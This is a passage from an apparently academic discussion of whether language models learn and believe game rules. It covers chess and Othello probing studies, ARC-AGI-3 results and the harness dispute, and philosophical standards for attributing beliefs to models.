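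Some researchers therefore test the parts separately. *CHESSQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) includes 11 tasks on the basic rules among its 50. In five, the model reads a position in FEN and identifies, for instance, where the pieces are, whether anyone is in check or which squares a piece controls. In three others, it lists moves. In the remaining three, it is given a series of one to fifteen moves and must produce the resulting position. If a model that fails to respond to a check also fails the task of detecting checks, that suggests it can't read the board. If it detects checks but fails to list the legal moves, that suggests it can't apply the rule. *ARE LARGE VISION LANGUAGE MODELS GOOD GAME PLAYERS?* (Wang, Zhuang and Wu, 2025) similarly separates perceiving the board, answering questions, following the rules and playing whole games, with pictures of six games as input.

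Asking a model to list all the legal moves is especially useful because the model must give the whole of W(s), while ordinary play reveals only one member at a time. But a list is still an answer to a question, and the model may not use the same knowledge when it plays. To test this, an experimenter could take one position and have the model state the relevant rule, list the legal moves, judge whether an opponent's move is legal, and choose its own move. A model that makes the same mistake on all four tasks probably has one mistaken idea, while one that goes wrong only in choosing its own move has knowledge that it isn't using when it plays.

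### From Othello-GPT to language models

The computer scientist Andrew Ng draws a much more hopeful conclusion from board games. In his letter *Does AI Understand the World?*, he is comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent, although he regards understanding as a matter for philosophy, not science. His main evidence is Othello-GPT, which he thinks discovered the board and the rules from lists of moves. He has "little doubt" that models trained on human text build world models too.

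Othello-GPT refutes the argument that training a network to predict the next item in a list can only teach it which items tend to follow which. When researchers edited the board inside the network to a position that no game could reach, the network produced the legal moves for that position. So this kind of training can give a network an internal record that it uses. Ng goes further than this result when he says that the network discovered the rules, but the evidence about the flanking rule points to many local detectors. The result also may not carry over to language models in general, for several reasons.

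In Othello, whether a move is legal depends only on the board and whose turn it is. Li and colleagues therefore knew exactly what to look for and could train a probe for every square on the board, but nobody could write a list comparable to those squares for what a newspaper article is about.

The rules of the game are exact, every synthetic game in the training data followed them, and the list of moves fully determines the board. But human writing contains mistakes, lies and fiction, and a model has to predict those as well as the truth. It may need to represent what a writer believes, or how people usually talk about a subject, more than how things are.

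The right answer is always known in Othello, so researchers can check each reading of the board and predict what an edit should do. But no program can supply the answers to most questions people have about a language model, such as whether it represents a character's motives.

Finally, Othello-GPT had a single task, and tracking the board helped with every prediction after the first. Chess is a small part of a language model's training text, and the model can reduce its errors far more by improving its grammar than by learning to detect a pinned bishop.

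The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games suggests how much this matters, since its record of the board was much less accurate than that of the version trained on random games, though it also had far fewer games to learn from. Human text is more like the championship games, in that people produced it for their own purposes and it covers some situations thoroughly and others hardly at all. Ng's inference is therefore a good reason to look for world models in language models and a poor guide to which ones are there. (He also mentions that models trained to follow instructions in English can follow them in other languages, which is separate evidence and perhaps better, since it comes from language models themselves.)

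### Games without instructions

In chess, a language model may be repeating what it has read. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to rule this out. The games are new and come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI score around the release in March was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, which also took part in the chess experiment.

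Later scores were higher. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls, among other things, what the model sees of its earlier moves. The second harness used features OpenAI had designed to manage this history. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The Next Web (2026) was sceptical, titling its article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

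This question resembles the one about MuZero and its mask, but there is a stronger case for counting the harness as part of the player. A mask supplies rules, whereas a harness that manages a game's history helps the model remember what it has seen, and the model still has to work out the rules from that. One could fairly say that Astra with this harness learned the games and that Astra without it learned many of them. The 99.9% score would be misleading only if it were quoted beside another model's score on the standard harness.

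The results count strongly against the idea that language models can only apply rules they have met in training. They also bear on Cummins's requirement that a system be able to revise a rule in light of evidence, since a player that starts without instructions has to give up its wrong guesses. But these games, like Othello, are closed worlds with exact rules. A high score also measures only behaviour, and a player might win by finding actions that work without forming a correct idea of what the other actions would do.

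### Standards for crediting a system with a belief

Someone who uses Dennett's intentional stance can credit a model with a belief whenever this helps to predict what it does. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask for more in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They are concerned with claims that some pattern in a model's internal activity represents what the model takes to be true, and they propose four standards for such a pattern, which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

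- Accuracy. It should be right about things that the model could be expected to get right.
- Coherence. It should fit together logically. The model shouldn't treat both a statement and its negation as true.
- Uniformity. The same pattern should work across different subjects and ways of putting things.
- Use. The model should use it in deciding what to do.

In chess, a player may not leave her own king in check. Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activity that seems to mark statements as true or false, and apply it to statements of the form "White may play this move".

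For accuracy, the reading should be right in most positions where White is in check. Coherence means that the model's readings should be consistent with one another. If the model marks as true that a queen is attacking White's king and that a certain knight move would leave the king in check, it should mark as false that White may play that move. Researchers can test coherence even where the model has misread the board, because they don't compare its readings with the actual position.

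For uniformity, the reading should work for checks by bishops as well as rooks, and for a diagram as well as FEN. Results from a simpler game suggest that this could be hard to achieve. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play noughts and crosses. The best one scored 73% when the prompt described the board in words and 44% when it drew the same board in typed characters. These scores measure the model's moves, not an internal pattern, but a model with one general way of representing the board should do less badly when the format changes.

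A probe alone can't establish that a model uses the information it represents. Nagar and Tan also gave their models boards that no game could reach. Probes distinguished these from possible boards perfectly at every layer, yet the models went on choosing moves as usual. They conclude that a model can represent information without acting on it. Their example is not ideal, since the models had no reason to treat impossible boards differently, and filling an empty square is still a sensible answer. For the rule about check, a better test would be to edit the model's activity so that it no longer represents the check. If the model uses that information, it should start to consider moves it had ruled out.

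All of this could succeed without showing that the model believes the rule. A model might have accurate, coherent and useful beliefs about which moves are legal in each position, but reach them by a process that merely executes the rule, as a move generator does. Before crediting it with the general rule, we would also want what it says about the rule to be connected with how it plays. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that in today's game a king may stay in check, and that the player who captures the king wins. A model that believes the rule should not only describe the game differently but also change its list of legal moves, stop objecting when its opponent ignores a check, and start looking for chances to take the king.

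In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes the more ambitious goal of explaining AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that White is in check or wanting to win the queen. An ideal method would keep a "thought log", a running record of these attitudes. He thinks existing methods fall well short of this. A probe finds only what its designer decided to look for, methods that find features automatically tend to yield single concepts rather than whole propositions, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what determines its answer.

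If such a log existed, it would make illegal moves much easier to diagnose. For example, a model might capture a pawn and leave its king in check. If the log contained no belief that the king was in check, the model would have misread the board. If it contained that belief but nothing about having to respond, the model would have either failed to apply the rule or lacked it. In the strangest case, the log would contain the judgment that the capture was illegal, and the model would have made the move knowing it was against the rules.
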